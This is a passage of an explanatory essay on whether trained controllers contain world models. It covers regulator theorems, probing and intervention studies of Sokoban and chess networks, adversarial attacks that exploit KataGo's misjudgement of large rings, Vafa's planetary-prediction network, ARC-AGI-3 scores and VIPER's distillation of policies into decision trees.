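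Different observers can attribute different models to the same regulator. Virgo and colleagues draw on the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who thought of beliefs as something we attribute to a system when doing so helps us make sense of it. The choice isn't arbitrary, because the regulator's behaviour must fit the beliefs attributed to it. But every good regulator meets this condition, so meeting it can't show that a drone's network knows more than a doorstop does. Virgo and colleagues reject Conant and Ashby's conclusion that making a model is a necessary part of designing a regulator.

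### Shared information

Ruffini uses description length to define a model in a way that doesn't depend on an observer. A regulator contains a model of its world if the shortest program for the world gets shorter when a program for the regulator is available to it. The number of bits this removes is the information the two share. The regulator doesn't have to contain a working copy of the world or behave like one.

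To measure success, Ruffini compares how many bits it takes to describe the world's output with the regulator on and with it off. If the output takes 1,000 bits with the regulator off and 100 with it on, the gap is 900. He then considers all the pairs of world and regulator that could have produced the regulated output, and treats shorter programs as more probable. The result has the form:

probability of a pair ≤ constant × 2^(shared information − gap)

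The upper limit on the probability halves for each bit by which the shared information falls short of the gap. If a pair shares 880 bits instead of 900, the limit is about a million times lower. Ruffini concludes that if the gap stays large across tasks, the regulator is very unlikely to have little information about its world.

That conclusion is hard to apply to a particular machine. A device might do nothing but hold down a pump's off switch. The pump's flow is complicated without the device and zero with it, so the gap is large. But the device can't share more information with the pump than its own short program contains. The bound gives this pair a low probability mainly because a complicated pump is an improbable explanation for a string of zeros. Ruffini explains that the probability takes only the regulated output into account, and that the unregulated run only sets the size of the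 gap. An engineer who has seen the pump run without the device already knows that the pump is complicated, however improbable that was beforehand.

### Encoding a model and using one

Richens and colleagues' theorem is the best evidence here that competence can require predictive information. However, they state clearly that it shows only that the agent's policy encodes a model. It doesn't show that the agent uses the model, for example to plan, and they make no deeper claim about what the agent knows.

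In the sugar factory, a player with a single target needs only one memorised table, which covers a small part of the factory's behaviour. Another player might memorise the best table for each of the twelve targets from 1,000 to 12,000 tons. After an output of 6,000 tons, these tables give 700 workers for a target of 8,000 tons and 800 workers for a target of 10,000. Someone who studied all twelve tables could work out the factory's equation, at least for the 72 combinations of previous output and workforce that don't run into the upper or lower limit on output. But the player only has to look up an entry, and may have no idea that there is an equation.

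Most of the learned controllers described earlier resemble the player with one table. The *MonoRace* network does one job, and nobody can give it an either-or goal. Sorokin and colleagues' network accepts many target shapes, but it only has to hold each requested shape, not choose between long sequences of events. Tokamaks and drones also have continuously varying states, while the theorem assumes a finite number of them. These controllers may still contain world models, but their success at their tasks doesn't prove that they do.

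A sufficiently general controller for a process that nobody can model would have a policy that encodes probabilities no person knew. People could recover them from its choices without examining its internals, so Lem's regulators would be less mysterious than he expected. But the result would be a long list of numbers, with no explanation of why any of them has the value it has. Even the environment with 20 states and five actions has 2,000 transition probabilities.

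People would also have to establish that the controller was competent enough for the theorem to apply. The failure rate compares the controller with the best possible agent, and working out how well that agent would do normally requires a model of the process. If experiments are easy to run, counting outcomes directly may be simpler. Twenty-five pushes of a door that opens half the time give an estimate with a typical error of 0.1, about the same as the guaranteed error limit of 0.105 from putting the corresponding questions to an agent with a failure rate of 0.1. Questioning the controller would be worthwhile mainly when experiments on the real process are slow, expensive or dangerous.

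A simple experiment shows that the engine controller uses its stored record. If someone changes *z* from −1 to −3 while the drag is still 1, the controller immediately pushes with a force of 3, as if the load had tripled, and the engine speeds up until *z* recovers. The theorems about policies can't replace an experiment like this because, as in the sugar factory, calculation and memory can produce the same policy. To tell them apart, researchers have to change something inside the controller and see whether its actions change to match.

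## What has been found inside trained networks

Anyone who knows the design of the engine controller can tell that its stored number *z* holds the size of the load. Nobody assigns meanings like this to the numbers inside a trained network, so researchers have to find a quantity, usually with a probe, before they can change it and watch the effect. Some of the most detailed results come from networks that play games, where researchers know the rules and can check every move.

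### Probes and interventions

Suppose trial and error had produced a network that ran the same engine without a load sensor. To look for the load inside the network, a researcher would run the engine under many known loads and record each neuron's activity. The researcher would then fit a probe. The simplest kind multiplies each neuron's activity by a weight and adds the results, with the weights chosen to bring the total as close as possible to the true load. With two neurons and weights of 1 and 2, activities of 0.6 and 0.2 give a reading of 0.6 + 2 × 0.2 = 1. Finally, the researcher would compare the probe's readings with the true loads on runs not used for the fitting.

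Accurate readings show that the load can be worked out from the network's activity, but the two neurons might still have no influence on the steam valve. The researcher can test this with an intervention like the one on *z*, changing the activity so that the probe reads 3 while the load stays at 1. The smallest such change adds 0.4 to the first neuron and 0.8 to the second, which brings both to 1 and the reading to 1 + 2 × 1 = 3. If the network uses this quantity, it should push as hard as a load of 3 requires. The prediction has to be that specific because almost any large disturbance will change a network's behaviour somehow.

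A probe can also mislead by computing the result itself instead of reading it from the network. *Excess Separability* (2026), in discussing how to detect test questions that leaked into a model's training data, notes that a flexible enough probe can recover anything that follows from the network's input. One safeguard is to train a second probe on the raw input and see how much worse it does.

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduced another safeguard, the control task, for networks that process language. Hewitt and Liang gave words random labels and trained a probe to predict them. The labels follow no pattern, so a probe can only memorise them. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on the random ones. A probe that scores 97% on the real labels and 94% on the random ones has a selectivity of only 3 points,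 and according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a low figure means nobody can tell what the probe has picked up. A probe that scores 90% and 40% is much better evidence, despite its lower accuracy. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reports that simple weighted sums tend to be more selective than complicated probes.

The difference in accuracy between real and shuffled labels can be large. *Refit the Probe* (2026) describes networks that track whether a count is odd or even. Probes trained on the real labels were right at least 99.97% of the time, while probes trained on shuffled labels stayed within 0.2 points of 50%. A weakness of this control is that its score depends partly on the network and not only on the probe. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), accuracy on random labels fell substantially when a random network replaced the trained one.

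Negative results are weaker evidence than positive ones. If a probe can't recover the load from a weighted sum of neuron activations, the network may still encode it in a more complicated form. If a researcher deletes the combination of neurons that the probe reads and the network's behavior doesn't change, the network may encode the same information in another combination.

### A plan in a puzzle-solving network

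In the puzzle Sokoban, a player on an 8-by-8 grid has to push four boxes onto four targets. The player can't pull boxes, so a box in a corner stays there, and one careless push can make a level impossible to solve.

Arthur Guez and colleagues designed a network for this game in 2019 and found that it solved more levels when it had extra computing time before its first move. A planner would also do this, but the network was model-free, meaning nobody gave it a component for predicting what an action would do. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Bush, Chung and colleagues trained a network of the same type on 250 million moves, after which it solved 97.3% of new levels. They then looked inside it for a plan.

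Each of the network's three layers stores 32 numbers for every square and updates them three times before each move. Bush and colleagues trained probes to read, for each square, the direction from which the player would next step onto it and the direction in which the player would next push a box off it. The possible answers were the four directions and "never". A probe with 32 weights for each of these five answers has only 160 weights, far too few to solve Sokoban by itself.

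Most squares never have a box on them, so a probe that always predicted "never" would be right most of the time. The researchers therefore used the F1 score, which is high only if the probe finds most of the real cases and raises few false alarms. In the second layer, the probes scored between 0.91 and 0.93 for the four directions of a box. Probes given the same square of the raw puzzle scored 0 for three of the directions and 0.31 for the fourth. When both kinds of probe were also given the neighbouring squares, they scored about 0.93 and 0.41 respectively.

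Bush and colleagues also tested the idea that the network stores its plan as a list of its next ten moves. Probes for these moves did only slightly better than probes on the raw puzzle, even with 64 times as many weights. The network's plan is more like a map with arrows. The arrows usually form connected routes from boxes to targets, and the routes grow from both ends. In one level, the first route went through a corridor that the box would have blocked, and within a few updates the network replaced it with a longer route that worked.

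To test whether the network used this map, the researchers designed levels with a short and a long route and made 200 of each kind by rotating and reflecting them. Without intervention, the network took the short route. The researchers then added the probe's weights for "never" to the stored numbers along the short route, and the weights for the appropriate direction to those at the start of the long one. An intervention counted as a success if the network then solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they repeated this with random weights of a similar size.

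| Layer changed | Player's route | Player's route, random weights | Box's route | Box's route, random weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Random changes produced the long route in up to a third of cases, so a 56% success rate is less impressive than it looks. The results for the third layer are hard to explain unless the network acts on its map.

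When the researchers made the player stand still for five steps, giving the network extra time to compute, the decoded plan predicted the player's later moves more accurately. They also built 200 levels in which the obvious first push blocks a corridor that the player needs later. The network solved none of these without extra time and the vast majority with it. It could also solve levels of this kind without extra time when the researchers wrote part of the right plan into it. During training, the network began to benefit from extra time in the same period that its plans became decodable.

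These levels were mostly small and made for the purpose. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, tested a similar network on difficult standard levels, and their results show how far reading and steering can come apart:

| What the probe reads | F1 score | Interventions that changed the action as intended |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Direction of each box | 0.86 | 49% |
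| Direction of the player | 0.72 | 7% |
| Which box moves next | 0.74 | 5.5% |

The third probe predicts the next box fairly well but barely steers the network. The success rate for interventions on box directions rises to 82.5% if working for any of the three alternative directions counts as a success. Interventions often failed when they would have pushed a box into a hopeless position. The same probe predicted at least 90% of box movements 50 steps in advance.

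Giving the network six steps of thinking time before it moved raised its success rate by 4.7%. Taufeeque and colleagues also noticed that the player sometimes walked in a circle early in a level, although every step costs reward. The network had apparently learned to gain computing time this way. The plans decoded from the network were worse than usual when these circles began and improved faster than usual while they lasted, and the six steps of thinking time removed about three-quarters of the early circles.

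### How the network builds its plan

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out much of the mechanism by reading the network's numbers without probes. The three layers have 96 channels in total, and each channel holds one number per square. Of these channels, 59 mark paths. For example, a high number in a "box right" channel means that a box on that square will go right. When the researchers erased what the 59 path channels had stored from earlier steps, the solve rate dropped by 57.6%. Erasing the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%, while erasing 37 randomly chosen path channels reduced it by 41.3%.

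The weights between the channels extend the paths. If a square has a high number in "box right", the weights raise the number for the next square to the right, since that is where the box would end up. Other weights extend paths backwards from the targets. Walls add negative numbers, which spread back along a path and erase it, so that another can take its place. If two paths start from the same square in different directions, each suppresses the other until only the stronger remains. When the researchers cut the connections responsible for this, both paths stayed active.

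The weights encode where a box ends up after a push, so they contain part of a model of the game. The theorems about world models could show at most that a policy encodes such information, but here researchers can see the network using it to work out a route. The sugar factory left open whether a good player is calculating or remembering, and this evidence shows that this network is calculating.

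The analysis also let Taufeeque and colleagues predict a mistake. The network does not measure path length, but it usually takes the shorter of two paths because the shorter one tends to connect a box to a target first. The researchers used this to make the network take the longer path. This is a demanding test because they would not have predicted this mistake from an account that only described good play.

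In 2024 the team had reported, with low confidence, no sign that the network compared several plans, but the competition between paths is at least a simple form of comparison. The work also showed that some probes steer badly because they give weight to channels that merely correlate with the plan. Changing the player's path channels directly succeeded in 53% of cases, compared with 21% for the best probe result. Twenty-one of the 96 channels still have no label, but the main mechanisms also appeared in four other networks that the team trained separately.

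### Look-ahead in chess

Leela Chess Zero is a strong chess program that combines a network with a conventional search through possible moves. The network can choose a move by itself, in a single pass through its 15 layers. It has about 109 million adjustable numbers, according to *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025), and keeps separate activity for each of the 64 squares. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) asked in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* whether the network looks ahead when the search is switched off.

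"Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network" used activation patching, which involves running the network on a position and on an altered version of it, copying the activity for one square from the altered run into the original one, and measuring how much less likely the right move becomes. Patching the squares where pieces would land later in the best line of play had an unusually large effect. Some of the network's components also carried information from the square where the third move would land back to the square of the first. The third move is the player's own next turn, so in these positions the network's choice depends on a move that comes after the opponent's reply.

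Jenner and colleagues listed several limits. They had no precise description of how the look-ahead works, and they did not test whether the network compares different lines of play. They also chose unusually complex positions, and chess may favour look-ahead more than other tasks do.

The mechanism may also work without determining the move. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeats these analyses on "forgotten" puzzles to find out whether look-ahead fails in them or something else overrides it. According to its subtitle, learned priors (general expectations about which moves are good) override look-ahead. The network can therefore work out the right continuation and still play something else, so a wrong move need not mean that a controller lacks the knowledge, which matters when inferring its knowledge from its behaviour.

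### Human concepts in AlphaZero

In the Sokoban and chess studies, researchers looked for the network's own future moves. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, looked instead for concepts that human players use to judge a position, which might include the balance of pieces or the safety of the king. AlphaZero's training included no human games and no reward for resembling people. Even so, the researchers could use probes to read many human concepts accurately from the trained network.

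McGrath and colleagues also probed versions of the network saved during training. Many of the concepts became readable at around the same time, and AlphaZero's knowledge of openings developed rapidly in the same period. They suggested that this was a critical period of rapid learning.

The finding suggests that some human chess concepts reflect the game itself, since a learner with no access to human play developed similar ones. But the study relied on probes, observation of the network's activity and analysis of its games, so it gives stronger evidence that the information was present than of how AlphaZero used it. Probes of this kind also can't find a concept that no human has, because somebody has to label the training examples. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*, later searched for new concepts without human labels and showed them to four grandmasters.

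### From boards to bodies

A probe for a racing drone's network would have to work differently from the Sokoban probes. Bush and colleagues could read the numbers for one square at a time because their network preserved the layout of the board. They point out that a network controlling a simulated body is unlikely to have such a layout, so researchers would have to probe a whole layer at once. Such a probe needs more weights, which makes the controls more important.

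Researchers have found some spatial information in networks that steer an agent through space. Taufeeque and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Erik Wijmans and others, who used probes on simulated agents that navigate without sight and reported finding maps in the agents' memories.

The *MonoRace* network's 24 inputs already include the position of the next gate, so a probe that found this position inside the network would reveal very little. A better target would be something not in the inputs, such as the drone's speed when it reaches the gate. The probe would have to predict this speed better than one trained on the 24 inputs alone. Researchers could then change the network's activations so that the probe reads a higher speed, and see whether the network slows the drone down, as it should if it uses a forecast of its speed.

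### Rules of thumb and stand-ins for concepts

A sceptic can accept most of these findings and still deny that the networks have anything like a concept of a box or a gate. Boge (2024) takes a cautious position of this kind in *Functional Concept Proxies and the Actually Smart Hans Problem*, arguing that networks develop functional concept proxies, internal patterns that function like a concept in some tasks but not in others.

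Boge's requirements for a concept are fairly modest. It must be stable but open to revision, and its holder must be able to combine it with other concepts in new ways. He borrows an example from the philosopher Elisabeth Camp, in which a dog treats a second dog sometimes as a hunting partner and sometimes as a threat, and a third always as a threat. The first dog seems to represent individuals and roles separately and to be able to recombine them. A proxy may lack such connections between representations, and altering the task slightly should reveal this. Boge adds that a network doesn't necessarily have concepts just because people can interpret its activity in terms of them.

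Boge's title refers to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to cues from the people around him. Networks can also succeed by using irrelevant cues. Boge is more interested in networks that succeed because they have picked up a real regularity for which people have no concept. That would fit Lem's unexplained regulators well. A standard probe would miss the regularity because nobody could label it.

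A more modest reading is that a network holds many local rules of thumb, each suited to one kind of situation. If so, changing one stored quantity should affect only the rules that use it, whereas in a unified model the change should alter every decision that depends on that quantity. The network should also use separate parts for situations that a unified model would handle with the same parts, whether familiar or unfamiliar.

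The Sokoban network partly fits both descriptions. Changes to a few squares redirected a whole route, as we would expect if it used a unified model. Yet the network builds its routes from local rules, each linking a square to its neighbours. Together these rules work as a model because the network applies them repeatedly and they correctly describe what a push does.

The network also uses the same rules on every square of the board, but this is because its designers chose an architecture that applies the same weights everywhere. They did not tie the four directions together in the same way, and what the network learned there is less unified. It has three channels for pushing a box up, six for down, five for left and six for right, whereas a person needs only one idea of pushing for all four. A fairer test of whether trial and error produces unified models would use an architecture that doesn't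 build in the unity.

Taufeeque and colleagues adapted the network from their 2024 study to larger levels and tested it on long, simple zigzag corridors. It solved all of them up to 15 by 15 and failed from 16 by 16 upwards, however long it ran. On its own, this looks like a proxy, because a person who could follow the corridor at 15 by 15 could also follow it at 16 by 16. But in 2025 the team multiplied the weights that extend paths by 1.4, and a network trained only on 10-by-10 boards solved a 40-by-40 level. In that case the rule for extending a path was already good enough for the larger board, and only its strength had to change.

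## What happens when the situation changes

The Sokoban network succeeded on small zigzag corridors, and its limit appeared only on larger ones. Changing the situation can expose such a limit without anyone looking inside the controller.

Two of the steam engine controllers show how such a test works. One adds a fixed extra push, and the other stores a record of the load. Both settle at the same speed under the load the push was chosen for, so the difference between them shows only under a different load.

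The fixed push is a simple shortcut, a rule that works in familiar situations for a reason that need not hold elsewhere. When a network picks up such rules in training, researchers call it shortcut learning. Researchers usually test a trained network on examples kept out of training. This catches a network that has only memorised its training examples, which networks can do. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* cites experiments from 2017 in which networks learned random labels perfectly, although they also generalised well when the labels were real. But testing on held-out examples does little to detect shortcuts, because these examples normally come from the same source as the rest, so a shortcut that worked in training works on them too.

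A fair test has to leave the controller enough information to act correctly, since even a skilled driver would fail if blindfolded. If the controller fails such a test, it lacked something it needed. Success is weaker evidence, because it rules out only the shortcuts that this particular change would have broken.

### Steering by the grass

In 1991 Dean Pomerleau, a graduate student at Carnegie Mellon University, was teaching a neural network to steer a Humvee. Like the cloned pilots, the network learned by copying a human, not by trial and error. On each trip Pomerleau drove for a few minutes while a computer recorded the camera's view and his responses, and then he let the network drive. According to Scientific American's *Can We Open the Black Box of AI?*, this went well until the Humvee approached a bridge and swerved, and Pomerleau had to grab the wheel to avoid a crash.

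He couldn't read the cause off the network's weights, so back in the laboratory he tested how the network responded to many different images. He eventually found that it had been judging the direction of the road by the roadside grass, and that the appearance of the bridge had disrupted this.

When a road has grass along both sides, following the grass and following the road require the same steering. Pomerleau's recorded driving therefore fitted both rules equally well, so training on it didn't favour the right one. Grass is a reasonable cue, and a person driving in fog might well use it. But a person also knows that the grass matters only because it marks the edge of the road, and can follow the parapet instead when the grass ends.

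### An opponent trained to beat KataGo

Pomerleau came across his bridge by accident. In Go, researchers built a program to search for situations that a strong player would mishandle.

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group, and the empty points next to the group are its liberties. A player captures a whole group by filling all its liberties. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, learned by playing against itself. Its network suggests moves and estimates who is winning, and a search then tries out sequences of moves.

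Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained opponents solely to beat the Go program KataGo. Each opponent began with random weights, played against a frozen copy of KataGo, and could consult KataGo's network when choosing its moves. The first opponent won 99.9% of its games against the network without search, by getting it to pass when passing lost the game under the scoring rules used for computer Go. In a sample of these games, the network forecast on average that it would win by about 134 points, one move before it lost by about 86.

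The researchers blocked this trick with a hand-written rule about passing and repeated the training. The new opponent found a different weakness:

| Positions KataGo searched per move | Games | Opponent's win rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

The researchers estimate that KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players when it searches 4,096 positions per move. Training the opponent took about 14% of the computing used to train KataGo. Yet the opponent plays Go badly and loses to human amateurs.

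The adversary wins by building a small group and letting KataGo surround it with a large ring of stones. It then surrounds the ring from outside and captures it. KataGo often has time to save the stones but plays elsewhere. KataGo's estimated chance of winning is above 99% for most of the game and often collapses only one move before the capture.

A person can do the same without a computer's help. Kellin Pelrine, a team member described as an amateur player in *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* (2023), learned the method from the opponent's game records. He won 14 of 15 games against a bot running a version of KataGo, the strongest bot then available on a public Go server. He also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, with which a human professional would practically never lose.

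### How KataGo may count liberties

David Wu, who created KataGo, proposed an explanation in the discussion under *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs*. Each layer of KataGo's network passes information only between neighbouring points of the board, so a natural way to count a group's liberties is to pass a running total from stone to stone. If four stones stand in a line and each has one liberty of its own, the total goes 1, 2, 3, 4, which is correct.

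A running total that travels round a ring has no end point, so it counts the same liberties again on each lap. If a large ring has four liberties left, the total is 4 after one lap, 8 after two and 12 after three, and the group looks safe when it is four moves from capture. To avoid this, the network would have to keep track of which liberties it had already counted. Programmers make the same mistake when they write code that explores a map of roads or wires and forget to mark the places already visited.

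Wu was over 70% confident that something like this is happening. As evidence, he reported that KataGo's misjudgement usually disappears when the position is edited to break the ring, even if the group inside is still surrounded. Wang and colleagues compared two positions that differed by a single stone, one with a closed ring and one without, and found that the network's activity differed sharply in a few channels of one layer. Both findings suggest that the ring itself causes the misjudgement, but neither shows that the network adds up liberties in the way Wu described.

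If Wu is right, KataGo uses a stand-in for the concept of a liberty, much as Boge described. Wu guessed that the stand-in is accurate in more than 99.9% of games, because large rings that matter are so rare that one appearing in professional play is usually news.

KataGo has a world model in the sense of the theorems, because its search applies the exact rules of Go and can predict the result of any sequence of moves. But there are far too many sequences to try them all, so the network's estimates determine which ones the search explores. Wang and colleagues took five positions in which KataGo could still have saved the game and let it search a billion positions from each. It chose a losing move every time because the network misjudged which groups were in danger.

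### Attempts at repair

At the end of 2022, Wu's project began using positions with rings to start a small share of KataGo's practice games. The original opponent soon stopped winning, but after some further training it won 47% of games against the repaired KataGo, still by capturing rings.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions of this repair and two others. One of these put KataGo through nine rounds in which it learned to resist an opponent and the opponent then learned to beat it again. The other replaced KataGo's type of network with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points of the board directly instead of passing information from neighbour to neighbour. Each time, the researchers trained new opponents:

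| Program | Opponent's method | Positions searched per move | Opponent's win rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift of two stones | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds | Ring | 512 | 81% |
| After nine rounds | Ring | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

In the gift attack, KataGo needlessly gives up two stones as if it could then take one back, but a rule against repeating positions forbids the recapture. One of the network's inputs marks moves that this rule forbids, so the network had the information it needed.

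The repairs had some effect. Two different opponents produced the 81% and the 42% in the table, and the one that won 81% of its games at 512 positions won only 4% at 4,096. But the nine rounds are the best evidence of what the network had learned. In each round, 18% of the training games were against an opponent that made rings, so examples were plentiful. The network learned to beat every earlier opponent, then lost to a new one whose rings had a different size or contained a different shape. Human players find these variations about equally easy to handle.

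The transformer's losses count against the part of Wu's explanation that depends on passing information between neighbours, although a transformer might still learn to count without keeping track. Tseng and colleagues suspected that training only on self-play was to blame, but later evidence makes it unlikely that this is the only cause. In 2025, Ju, Wu and colleagues, in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, trained two networks on a million games between strong human players. The conventional one was still vulnerable to rings. The other mixed conventional and transformer layers, and it reduced what they called the attack probability from 70.44% to 23.91%. However, they measured this on 24 games supplied by Wang and colleagues, and Tseng and colleagues had found that defending against a fixed attack is easy. A new opponent trained against the new network is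 a harder test.

KataGo remains extremely strong in ordinary play. According to The Korea Herald's *Shin Jin-seo becomes first pro to beat KataGo*, it had never lost an unofficial match to professionals who started with two extra stones, and some lost even with four. Then in July 2026 Shin, the world's top-ranked player, beat it 2–1 with two extra stones. The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) reports that he had studied KataGo for months and still wasn't confident he could beat it consistently with that handicap. By contrast, an amateur who knew about rings could beat an earlier version even after giving it nine extra stones.

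### Orbits without gravity

In Go, an opponent can steer the game towards a network's weak point. Planetary motion has no such opponent, and a network can predict it very well with rules that have little to do with gravity.

Under Newton's law, the force between two bodies is proportional to the product of their masses and inversely proportional to the square of the distance between them. Predicting an orbit doesn't require this law. If a planet on a circular orbit has moved 10 degrees since the last observation, it will move another 10 degrees in the same amount of time, whatever its mass. Elliptical orbits need a more complicated rule, which Kepler found decades before Newton explained it.

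*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), by Keyon Vafa and colleagues, tests a network of this kind. It predicted the paths of planets accurately, including paths that were not in its training data. The researchers then trained it a little further on new tasks and examined how it generalised. A network that used Newtonian mechanics should generalise according to quantities such as position, velocity and mass, but this one showed little tendency to do so. When the researchers adapted it to predict the force on a planet, its answers implied a nonsensical law of gravitation that changed with the part of the data they used.

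Vafa and colleagues concluded that the network had learned piecemeal rules of thumb. The law it used changed from one part of the data to another, whereas a network that relied on a single law should have applied the same one throughout. One could object that extra training shows what a network learns easily, not everything it contains, so the network may hold the right law in a form that the new task didn't use. But that doesn't easily explain why the law changed across the data.

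The network only predicts the planets' motion; it doesn't control it or pursue a goal. But a controller can also score high on one task by relying on a patchwork of local rules, which a new question about the same process can expose. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* calls this pattern fractured understanding, in which competence is spread over locally reliable fragments rather than unified in a few reusable principles.

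Feedback changes how much a patchwork matters. Each new measurement reveals whatever error is left, so a controller can get away with rules that would make poor forecasts. On the other hand, its mistakes affect what it meets next. When the Humvee swerved, the camera's view changed too, and the new view was even less like the ones in training. (For controllers that learn in simulators, any mismatch with the real machine is a changed situation as well.)

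### Games without instructions

All these tests measure whether a fixed skill works in a new case. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark released in March 2026, tests whether a system can learn a new skill during the test itself. It consists of small interactive environments, similar to video games, that come without instructions. The player has to act to find out what the controls do and what counts as success. People can solve all of the environments.

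According to the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, the best general-purpose AI model scored 0.5% when the benchmark was released. By late July, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had reached about 30%. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation reported two scores for OpenAI's model from the same day in September. The model scored 62.7% with the standard harness, the software that connects a model to the games and is the same for every company's models. It scored 99.9% with a different harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in view during a game.

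The lower figure is the one to compare with other models' scores. The model was the same in both cases, so much of its shortfall under the standard harness apparently came from lacking a good way to retain what it had already found out, rather than from an inability to work out a rule. A score like this therefore reflects both the model and its record-keeping.

These results undermine any general claim that trained networks fail as soon as a situation is unfamiliar. They are much weaker evidence about the networks that fly drones or hold plasmas in place. Nobody can put the *MonoRace* network into a new game, and its weights don't change after training. A high score also doesn't prove that a system would cope with every kind of novelty. The environments were new to the model, but once a benchmark is public, developers can train their models on puzzles in the same style.

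### Experts outside their practice

Tests of this kind measure how broad a skill is, but they don't distinguish minds from mechanisms. People fail them too. In 1973 the psychologists William Chase and Herbert Simon found that chess masters remember positions from real games far better than beginners do, but lose most of that advantage when the pieces are placed at random. The people who ran the sugar factory did worse when their target kept changing. But the engine controller with one stored number, which nobody thinks has a mind, works under a new load of any size.

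That is a good reply to the claim that one swerve at a bridge proves a network knows nothing about roads. It doesn't fully answer the Go result. Human players have hardly any practice with large rings either, yet Tseng and colleagues note that people can easily tell a novice how to defend against the attack. The novice already knows that a group's liberties are the empty points next to it, and this definition covers rings, so the novice needs no special training on them. KataGo's network had far more experience of Go than any person, but it still lost to a new variety of the attack after nine rounds of training on rings.

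A fairer objection is that nobody has attacked a human player in this way. Wang and colleagues' opponent practised against a frozen copy of KataGo that could not learn from its defeats. One participant in the discussion with Wu imagined querying a simulation of the chess champion Magnus Carlsen millions of times in the same way. That might well reveal positions that Carlsen would always misjudge. A person who lost several games to the same trick would also start to watch for it, whereas the bot that Pelrine beat 14 times could not. But this is a difference in the ability to learn after training, not in what the player knew before the games.

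We don't know what an attack on a frozen human expert would find. But the weakness in KataGo concerns one of the basic concepts of Go, and Pelrine could understand and exploit it without a computer's help. KataGo judges most groups better than any person, so it clearly knows a great deal about them, but it seems to lack the simple definition from which a beginner can work out that a ring is in danger.

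## Attempts to turn learned skill into rules and lessons

Kellin Pelrine learned a method for trapping KataGo by studying the games of a network that had found it by trial and error and could not explain it. Pelrine could then describe the method to other people in a few sentences, so what the network had learned could be put into words.

Researchers have also tried to fit readable rules to other learned policies or use the policies to teach people. If this works, the skill can be stated or taught in a form people can use. Failure is harder to interpret, because there may be a usable rule or lesson that nobody has found.

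### Growing a tree from a network

Distillation into rules means fitting a readable rule set or short program to the behaviour of a trained controller. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) introduced VIPER, which produces a decision tree. Earlier researchers had fitted the same kind of rule set to the behaviour of human pilots. A network is easier to copy than a pilot because researchers can compute its output for any situation, as often as they like.

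VIPER works in rounds:

1. Let the network control the system, and record each situation with the action it chose.
2. Fit a tree to the record.
3. Let the tree control the system, and record what the network would have done in each situation the tree reaches.
4. Add these to the record, fit a new tree, and repeat. At the end, keep the best tree.

The third step matters because a tree makes mistakes that the network doesn't. The tree may let a pole lean further than the network ever would, and the network's own attempts contain no example of recovering from that.

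An older method, DAGGER, already worked this way. Bastani and colleagues added a way to decide which situations are most important for the tree to get right. For each situation, VIPER subtracts the value of the worst action from the value of the network's choice. If the network's choice is worth 10 and the worst action is worth 2, the difference is 8. If the worst action is worth 9.9, the difference is 0.1 and the choice hardly matters. VIPER makes the first situation 80 times as likely as the second to appear in the sample used to fit the tree.

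Counting how often a tree matches the network can be very misleading, because a tree that matches more often can perform much worse. Bastani and colleagues showed this with an example like this one. The network goes left along a corridor and turns off just before the end to collect a prize of 99. One tree copies every step except the turn and gets nothing. Another tree always goes right, so it chooses differently from the network almost everywhere, but it collects a prize of 98.5 at the other end.

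They tested VIPER on the video game Pong, in which two players hit a ball back and forth. Scores run from −21 to 21, and the network always scored 21. The number of nodes (tests and final actions) that a tree needed depended on the score required:

| Score | Nodes with VIPER | Nodes with DAGGER |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 31 | 127 |
| 20 | 127 | 3,459 |
| 21 | 769 | 7,967 |

Gaining the last point made VIPER's tree six times as large. The larger tree resembles the short rule with a long list of exceptions in the discussion of description length.

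The trees VIPER produced for other tasks varied widely in size. For balancing a pole while moving the cart to the right, a tree with a single test and two possible actions got the maximum score, so the network's policy was more complicated than the task required. For a simulated running robot called the half-cheetah, the tree had 9,757 nodes and kept about 96% of the network's score. It described roughly the right behaviour, but few people would call it readable.

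### Proofs about a tree

Bastani and colleagues mainly wanted trees that a computer could check. They built a simplified Pong in which a wall replaces the opponent, and VIPER produced a 31-node tree that played perfectly in tests. A program then searched for a starting position from which the tree could lose and found one near the edge of the screen, where the paddle moved back and forth and could miss the ball. The researchers added one test to the top of the tree to choose a safer action there, and the program proved that the repaired tree never loses.

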